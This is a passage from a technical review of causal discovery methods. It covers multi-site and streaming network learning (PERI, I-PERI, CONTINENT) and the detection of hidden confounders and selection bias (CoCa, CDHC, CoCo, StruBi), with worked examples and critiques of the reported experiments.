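PERI's perfect results on REGED are impressive, but they depend a lot on its use of GLOBE's score. With BIC instead, PERI did about as well on 15 genes as LiNGAM and NOTEARS-ADMM. On the Sachs data, no method beat an empty network, which would score 17. Each setting in that data involves a different intervention, which violates PERI's assumption that all sites share one network.

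### Sites that follow different policies

PERI assumes that all sites share one causal network, although the strength of the effects may vary. A hospital's treatment policy can break this assumption by removing an arrow. PERI's forerunner still outperformed its rivals in a simulation of such a case. Mian and colleagues suggest that including an unnecessary arrow does little harm at one site, whereas leaving it out does a lot of harm at the others.

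Baldo and Assaad drop the assumption in I-PERI, which appeared at ICML 2026, and use the differences between sites to direct more edges. I-PERI first looks for the network that all the local ones derive from. When a site computes its regret, it ignores any proposed edge that its own network lacks, so an edge that a local policy removed does not count against the proposal. The server then directs some of the remaining edges using colliders that appear only at certain sites.

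Suppose the severity of an illness affects the choice of drug, and both affect the patient's recovery. Every pair of variables has an edge, so the network implies no independences and PERI cannot direct any of the edges. Now suppose one hospital chooses the drug without regard to severity. Severity and drug are independent there, which leaves the collider severity → recovery ← drug. I-PERI can then direct both edges into recovery for all the hospitals, without being told about the policy. The edge between severity and drug stays undirected. With only two variables there can be no collider, so I-PERI can direct no more edges than PERI.

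The theory requires at least one site without interventions and an accurate local network at every site. In simulations with eight variables, I-PERI reached an SHD of 4.4 and an F₁ of 0.74, compared with 8.4 and 0.64 for PERI. The advantage shrank in larger networks. With 20 variables, I-PERI still had the lower SHD, 27.8 against 30.0, but PERI had the higher F₁, 0.56 against 0.51.

The set-up also favoured I-PERI. Baldo and Assaad added triangles like the one in the hospital example, preferred interventions that expose new colliders, and chose random seeds for which the local networks already had an F₁ above 0.85. The experiments show that I-PERI can use such colliders when they exist, but not how often real hospital policies produce them.

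### CONTINENT: updating networks as episodes arrive

CONTINENT handles episodes that arrive one after another from an unknown number of contexts. It keeps a list of causal networks, each with the data it was learned from. GLOBE learns the first network from the first episode. When another episode arrives, CONTINENT uses each stored network to predict every variable from its parents. It then compares the prediction errors in the new episode with those in the network's stored data using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and corrects for testing several variables at once.

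If the errors match, CONTINENT adds the episode to the stored data and leaves the network unchanged. If the episode matches no stored network, GLOBE learns a new one from that episode alone.

A network learned from a single biased episode can be wrong, as the winter ozone data show. CONTINENT therefore tries to merge pairs of its stored networks at regular intervals. If two datasets pass the residual test, GLOBE learns a new network from the combined data, and CONTINENT keeps it if the score improves significantly. After the last episode, CONTINENT considers merging all remaining pairs without requiring the test.

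The guarantees depend on two assumptions about selection. One is ignorability, which means that, after enough episodes, selection no longer distorts how the variables depend on each other. In the ozone example, this requires data from both warm and cold months. The formal condition also requires any variable without parents to be independent of the selection. Temperature violates this in the example, because it has no parents but depends on the season. Mian and colleagues rely on the looser idea that the episodes eventually cover the whole population.

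Detectable selection means that if a mechanism differs between two contexts, the difference shows in every subpopulation that an episode might come from. The ozone example seems to violate this too. Ozone stops rising only above a certain temperature, so a cool-season episode from the hot region could look just like a Swiss one, and CONTINENT would pool it with the Swiss data.

Mian and colleagues prove that, given detectable selection, CONTINENT never adds an episode to data from the wrong context. If ignorability also holds, it finds the right equivalence class for each context in the limit. But the guarantee against wrong merges assumes that the test makes no errors. With two episodes of 1,000 samples each, ten variables and an overall significance level of 5%, the test will usually miss a change unless the cumulative distributions of some variable's errors differ by at least about 8 percentage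 points, which corresponds to a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Mian acknowledges that wrong merges happen "quite often" in practice. CONTINENT has no step that splits data again, so one wrong merge can cause errors in the rest of the search.

### Testing CONTINENT

Mian and colleagues simulated networks of 5, 10 and 15 variables. To create selection bias, they sorted the samples by a randomly chosen variable before dividing them into ten episodes of 1,000. CONTINENT came closer to the true network than all its competitors in this experiment and in a second one with unknown interventions.

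The comparison handicapped some methods and favoured others. GLOBE, GES and RESIT learned a separate network from each episode, and the researchers then took the union of the edges. This is a serious handicap because false edges accumulate. If each run has a 5% chance of adding a particular false edge, the union of ten independent runs contains it 40% of the time. Multi-group LiNGAM and JCI-PC, a version of PC for several contexts, had the advantage of receiving all the episodes at once. For the selection experiment, the most informative comparison would have been with GLOBE run on all 10,000 samples together, since pooling the slices restores the original unbiased dataset. That would have shown how much accuracy CONTINENT loses by learning as the data arrive.

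In the hardest experiment, the episodes came from different causal networks. CONTINENT learned from some of them and then had to say which stored network lay behind each held-out episode, choosing the one that compressed it best. The results, with SHD and SID normalised, were:

| Measure | 5 variables | 10 variables | 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
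| SID (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SHD (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

If SID was divided by the number of ordered pairs, about 3 of 20 predictions were wrong with five variables and about 137 of 210 with fifteen. The smallest networks are useful, but the largest would mislead anyone planning an intervention. Mian and colleagues did not test any competing methods here, arguing that none can handle several networks. They could still have run GLOBE on each held-out episode alone to see whether the stored networks help.

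CONTINENT must also estimate the number of networks. Under selection bias, it kept about two on average when there was only one. With interventions, it ended with almost three, and the correct number was three, although Mian's thesis reports almost four for what appears to be the same experiment. A correct count doesn't guarantee that the episodes are grouped correctly.

CONTINENT avoids relearning everything when an episode arrives, but it keeps all the old data because later tests and merges need them. Storage therefore grows with every episode, and a hospital that must delete old records could not use the method in this form. Mian also notes that the guarantees do not cover hidden confounders or selection that distorts the data however many episodes arrive, and telling these two apart is a separate problem. Mian has since turned to missing data more generally with LoGIC, a method that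 combines causal discovery with filling in missing values, presented at AISTATS in May 2026.

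## Detecting and placing hidden confounders

GLOBE, ORION, PERI and CONTINENT all assume causal sufficiency, so none of them can report that an important variable is missing from the data. They draw extra arrows instead. Suppose a storm (Z) raises four rivers, X₁ to X₄, none of which flows into another, and nobody recorded the storm. The rivers follow

Xᵢ := bᵢZ + Nᵢ,

where the loading bᵢ is the strength of the storm's effect on river i. Let the loadings be 1, 2, 0.5 and 3, and let Z and every noise term have a variance of 1. The first two rivers then have a correlation of 0.63. Given the levels of the other two, the correlation falls to 0.16, because those levels indicate roughly how bad the storm was. It doesn't fall to zero, because they indicate it only roughly.

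Any two effects of Z stay dependent whichever measured variables we condition on, so a network that matches the independences in the data must link every pair of them, forming a fully linked group called a clique. Four effects produce six false edges, and ten produce 45. A clique also suggests that a variable is missing from the data.

### CoCa: a cause or a common cause?

In *We Are Not Your Real Parents*, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2019) started with a simpler problem. They asked whether variables X₁ to Xₘ jointly cause Y, or whether an unmeasured Z causes them all. Finding values of Z that make the Xs and Y independent given Z does not settle this, because Z has a free value for every sample and can simply copy the Xs. A fair comparison therefore has to take the complexity of Z into account.

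Their method, CoCa (Confounded or Causal), compares how many bits it takes to describe the data under each explanation. In the causal model, Y is a weighted sum of the Xs plus Gaussian noise. In the confounded model, which is probabilistic principal component analysis, every variable, including Y, is a weighted sum of a few hidden Gaussian factors Z plus noise. CoCa averages the probability of the data over all possible weights, rather than choosing the best weights or fitting particular values of Z. The description length is the negative logarithm of that average, so a model that fits only with finely tuned weights gets a long description. CoCa chooses the explanation with the shorter description and uses the relative difference in length as its confidence.

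With unlimited data, CoCa chooses the right model, provided one of the two is true and there are fewer hidden factors than Xs. But both models are narrow, and the causal one requires the Xs to be independent of each other. For example, neither model is true if rain and wet soil both raise a river and rain also wets the soil. Kaltenpoth calls the all-or-nothing choice between the two models "a highly unrealistic assumption".

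In simulations with three hidden factors, CoCa was almost always right with nine Xs and much less reliable with one. This is expected, because X → Y, Y → X and a hidden common cause can all produce the same linear Gaussian pair. Two rival methods by Janzing and Schölkopf had about the same overall accuracy with three and six Xs, but CoCa's most confident answers were clearly more accurate than theirs. Differences in scale may have helped CoCa, because unless the researchers standardised the data, the Xs in the all-Gaussian simulations had a variance of 1 in the causal cases and about 4 on average in the confounded ones.

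Results on real data were mixed. Kaltenpoth judged 41 of 47 pairs from the Tübingen benchmark to be mainly causal and the other six mainly confounded. Over all the pairs, CoCa was about as accurate as always answering "causal", which would be right for 87% of them. An optical experiment is more convincing because the experimenters controlled the confounding. A photodiode measured the brightness of an image on a screen, while two LEDs with a shared random signal disturbed both the photodiode and the camera recording the image. As the LEDs became brighter relative to the screen, CoCa's answer moved steadily from causal to confounded, and its confidence was lowest around the midpoint.

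### CDHC: why four effects are enough

CoCa gives one answer for all the variables together. *Causal Discovery with Hidden Confounders using the Algorithmic Markov Condition* (Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2023) presents CDHC, which learns a network that can contain both arrows between measured variables and several hidden confounders.

The four rivers show why this is possible. The covariance of two rivers is the product of their loadings, σᵢⱼ = bᵢbⱼ, which gives

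σ₁₂ = 2, σ₁₃ = 0.5, σ₁₄ = 3, σ₂₃ = 1, σ₂₄ = 6, σ₃₄ = 1.5.

Four loadings fix six covariances, so the covariances have to satisfy two equations:

σ₁₂σ₃₄ = σ₁₃σ₂₄ = σ₁₄σ₂₃ = 3.

Each product contains all four loadings once. The covariances also reveal the loadings themselves, for example

b₁² = σ₁₂σ₁₃/σ₂₃ = 2 × 0.5/1 = 1.

Only the overall sign stays open, because the data look the same whether Z measures storminess or calm.

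Six arrows between the rivers could reproduce the same covariances, but only if their strengths happened to satisfy the two equations. Under the algorithmic Markov condition, such a coincidence is evidence against the network, because a shorter description exists. With 1,000 samples, BIC adds about 5 bits per parameter, so replacing six arrows with four loadings saves about 10 bits. With ten effects, replacing 45 arrows with ten loadings saves about 170 bits. With three effects, three loadings replace three arrows, so nothing is saved and there is no equation to check.

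The proof that CDHC's model can be identified needs the following assumptions:

- All relations are linear, and the confounders and noise terms are Gaussian.
- The confounders are independent and have no causes of their own. If one confounder caused another, the data would look the same as if it acted directly on the other's effects.
- The measured variables fall into separate groups of at least four, and each group has a confounder that affects all its members.
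- Besides the arrows from its confounder, a group of k variables has at most k − 4 incoming arrows, including those between members. A group of four can have none and a group of six can have two.
- Variables that still depend on each other given the confounder do not satisfy the product equations by accident. The paper's main text refers to this third numbered condition without stating it. The proof in the appendix uses it, and Kaltenpoth's thesis spells it out.

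These assumptions are enough to identify the number of confounders and their loadings. Identifying the arrows between measured variables also requires all noise terms to have the same variance. This condition is fragile, since recording one river in feet and the others in metres would violate it. Kaltenpoth later showed that non-Gaussian noise can replace the equal-variance condition. He also proved that the limit on incoming arrows is unnecessary in very large random networks, because they almost always contain four suitable variables for each effect.

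### How CDHC searches

CDHC works on top of an ordinary algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency, such as GES or NOTEARS:

1. The base algorithm learns a network from the measured variables.
2. For each variable, CDHC takes the Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. This is a first guess at a group with a shared confounder. Searching for exact cliques would be slow, and in real samples some of their edges are missing.
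3. CDHC adds a hidden Z with arrows to the group. It then adds variables to the group one at a time while this shortens the description, and afterwards removes variables in the same way.
4. It draws a value of Z for every sample, given the measured values, and runs the base algorithm again with Z as an extra column.
5. It keeps the best of the networks from all these starting points and repeats the process until the network stops changing.

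For the rivers, GES would first link all six pairs. Once Z is a column in the data, those links are no longer needed. It matters that CDHC draws Z at random in step 4 instead of using its best estimate. If the fitted model is right, the data with the random draws look as if someone had measured Z. The best estimate would be a fixed function of the river levels, and the rivers would still depend on each other given that estimate.

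Kaltenpoth and Vreeken say the running time is roughly that of the base algorithm. But their pseudocode runs the base algorithm once per variable in every round. The experiments still took only minutes on a laptop.

### Confounders missed but not invented

Without the linear Gaussian assumptions, the theory gives a weaker, one-sided guarantee. If adding a hidden variable shortens the shortest possible description of the distribution, then the true mechanism contains a hidden variable. This follows from the algorithmic Markov condition. If nothing is hidden, the true network over the measured variables already gives the shortest description, and adding a hidden variable cannot shorten it. The method should therefore not report a confounder when there is none. It can still miss one, because a confounder of just two rivers, for example, may not shorten the description at all.

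The shortest description cannot be computed, so CDHC uses MDL instead. With MDL, the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data. In a finite sample, chance correlations can make a nonexistent confounder seem worth including.

The true distribution must also belong to one of the model classes under consideration. Suppose four crops yield less the further the temperature is from 20 °C, in either direction, and temperatures are spread symmetrically around 20 °C. Temperature is then uncorrelated with every yield, and the covariances between the yields satisfy the product equations exactly. A linear method would infer a hidden confounder however much data it had, even though the common cause, temperature, is in the dataset.

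Kaltenpoth and Vreeken prove that CDHC finds the right groups in the limit if all its assumptions hold and the base algorithm is consistent. The guarantee does not cover the directions of the arrows between measured variables.

### How well CDHC did

The main simulation had 1,000 datasets with 50 variables, ten of which shared a confounder. CDHC with GES reached an average F₁ of 0.53 for the whole network, against 0.21 for GES alone. The simulated networks were much denser than the theory allows. Each possible edge had a 30% chance of existing, so a variable had about seven parents on average. That means about 70 arrows entered the group of ten, while the identification proof allows six. CDHC helped even so, but the experiment gives little evidence of how well it works when its assumptions hold.

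The next experiment varied the number of confounders, each with five effects of its own. The competitors were GFCI, DCD and 3off2. GFCI belongs to the family of FCI (Fast Causal Inference), a relative of PC that allows for hidden confounders. DCD uses continuous optimisation and 3off2 uses information measures. All three can mark a pair of variables as confounded, but they do not model the confounder itself. For the four rivers they could at best report six confounded pairs, which might have one common cause or six. The F₁ scores for finding the confounded groups were:

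| Confounders | CDHC | DCD | 3off2 | GFCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

CDHC loses about two thirds of its score by the time there are five confounders, so Kaltenpoth and Vreeken's statement that "only CDHC maintains its performance" as confounders are added fits the first three rows at most. Even its best F₁, 0.43, is modest. A method would get that score by naming nine variables, three of which belong to the true group of five. CDHC is clearly the best of the four methods, and its lead over DCD grows from 0.08 with one confounder to 0.24 with three. Part of that lead comes from the task, since methods that only mark pairs were not built to separate one group from another.

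Kaltenpoth and Vreeken tested CDHC on real data from the DNA repair network of the bacterium *E. coli*, with 60 measurements of eight genes taken over five hours. They withheld the gene lexA, which affects the other seven. CDHC inferred a single confounder and linked it to five of the seven genes. GFCI marked only three pairs as definitely confounded, and DCD marked many pairs as confounded but did not connect them to one cause.

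This is encouraging for such a small sample, but the test couldn't show whether CDHC tends to link a confounder to too many genes. Because lexA affects every other gene, a method that always linked its confounder to everything would also have scored seven out of seven. The measurements are also a time series, and levels that rise and fall together for any reason can look like the effects of a hidden cause.

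The lung cancer data from REGED allowed a better test, because wrongly including an unrelated gene counted against a method. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken hid a gene with at least five effects and mixed those effects with an equal number of unrelated genes. CDHC again beat GFCI, DCD, 3off2 and NOTEARS, even though the relations in this data are nonlinear.

### Nonlinear measurements

*Nonlinear Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2023) relaxes the assumption of linearity. It still assumes a linear network with hidden confounders, but treats each measured variable as a distorted version of its value in that network, as when an instrument records on a logarithmic scale. A variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to encode and reconstruct data, learns the distortions, arrows and loadings together.

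The new assumption is that each distortion acts on one variable and is smooth and invertible. This doesn't cover the crop example, because the same yield can result from too much heat or too much cold. The model is identifiable under additional conditions on the distortions, but Kaltenpoth proves that the score is consistent only for the case without distortions. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the method outperformed other methods for hidden confounders.

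### Using differences between contexts

*Identifying Confounding from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Mameche, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2024) makes no assumptions about the form of the causal relations. Its method, CoCo, instead requires data from several contexts and a confounder that changes between them. When the confounder changes, the mechanisms of all the variables it affects appear to change at once.

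Take X := Z + N_X and Y := X + Z + N_Y, where Z is hidden and N_X has variance 1. If the variance of Z rises from 1 to 4 between two hospitals, the variance of X rises from 2 to 5, and the slope of Y on X rises from 1.5 to 1.8. Both mechanisms seem to have changed, although only Z did. (The paper gives this very case as an exception in which the slope stays the same, but its formula for the slope omits a term.)

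CoCo tests whether each variable's mechanism differs between every pair of contexts and groups the contexts in which the mechanism stays the same. It then uses mutual information to measure whether two variables have more similar groupings than chance would produce, and clusters variables whose mechanisms shift together. This works only if the true mechanisms shift independently and stay the same across most pairs of contexts. For example, a new policy that changes several treatments at once would look like a confounder.

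In simulations, CoCo clearly beat versions of FCI, including one adapted to several contexts, but it failed when shifts were absent or too frequent. When Mameche and colleagues hid the protein PKC in the Sachs protein data, CoCo found a confounder with all of PKC's direct effects and two false ones. When they hid other proteins, CoCo kept reporting that Raf and Mek were confounded. Mameche and colleagues suggest an unmeasured cause, but it could also be a repeated false positive. With nine contexts, variables can easily shift together by chance. If each of ten variables shifted in one randomly chosen context, about five of the 45 pairs would do so.

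*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses the same idea to check estimates of treatment effects. If the mechanisms are dependent, a confounder may be missing. Ahmed Musa's master's thesis in Vreeken's group makes the opposite assumption to CoCo. According to CISPA, his method, Regressception, handles linear relations whose noise varies between contexts while the confounders' distribution stays the same. Confounding then biases a regression in a pattern that the method can test for.

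### Telling confounding from selection

Selection bias can also make mechanisms shift together, and CoCo cannot distinguish it from hidden confounding. FCI allows for both, but *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) notes that FCI leaves "significant ambiguities" about selection. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, NeurIPS 2026) introduces StruBi, which uses the set of variables that shift to distinguish confounding from selection bias.

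A change in a hidden confounder shifts only the variables it directly affects, while a change in selection shifts everything upstream of the selection. Consider rain → river → flooded cellars again, and suppose unmeasured groundwater affects both the river and the cellars. If groundwater differs between regions, the mechanisms of the river and the cellars appear to shift, but the distribution of rain stays the same. Suppose instead that the data come from insurance claims and include only days with enough flooding. If insurers in different regions set different thresholds, all three variables shift, because days with worse flooding also tend to have higher rivers and more rain.

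StruBi first finds groups of variables that shift together, much as CoCo does. It then divides the size of each group by the total number of variables in the group and its ancestors. This ratio should be 1 for selection and lower for confounding, and StruBi sets the boundary at 0.6. Finding the ancestors requires a causal network over the measured variables, which StruBi can get from TOPIC. The method also needs several contexts with sparse, independent shifts.

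In small networks, the boundary can lead StruBi to mistake confounding for selection. In the groundwater example, two of three variables shift, so the ratio is 0.67 and StruBi would wrongly report selection. If a confounder affected only rain and the river, the ratio would be 1, as it is under selection. Nanavati and colleagues argue that selection is then the simpler explanation because it needs fewer arrows, but it can still be wrong. Their simulations left out confounders whose effects form such a closed group, which are the hardest cases.

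Within those limits, StruBi beat CoCo, two versions of FCI and a recent method for selection bias by a wide margin on simulated networks of 3 to 13 variables. It did about as well with a network learned by TOPIC as with the true one.

On the Sachs data, Nanavati and colleagues hid PKC to create confounding. In a second test, they created selection bias by keeping only the samples with the highest 20% of PKC values before hiding it. StruBi correctly identified the problem both times. For confounding, it found three of PKC's four direct effects and two indirect ones. For selection, Nanavati and colleagues report that it found six of PKC's eight ancestors, but PKC can't have eight ancestors in an acyclic network, because at least six of the ten remaining proteins are its descendants, which leaves at most four. The tests are therefore better evidence that StruBi can tell confounding from selection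 bias than that it can find the affected proteins.
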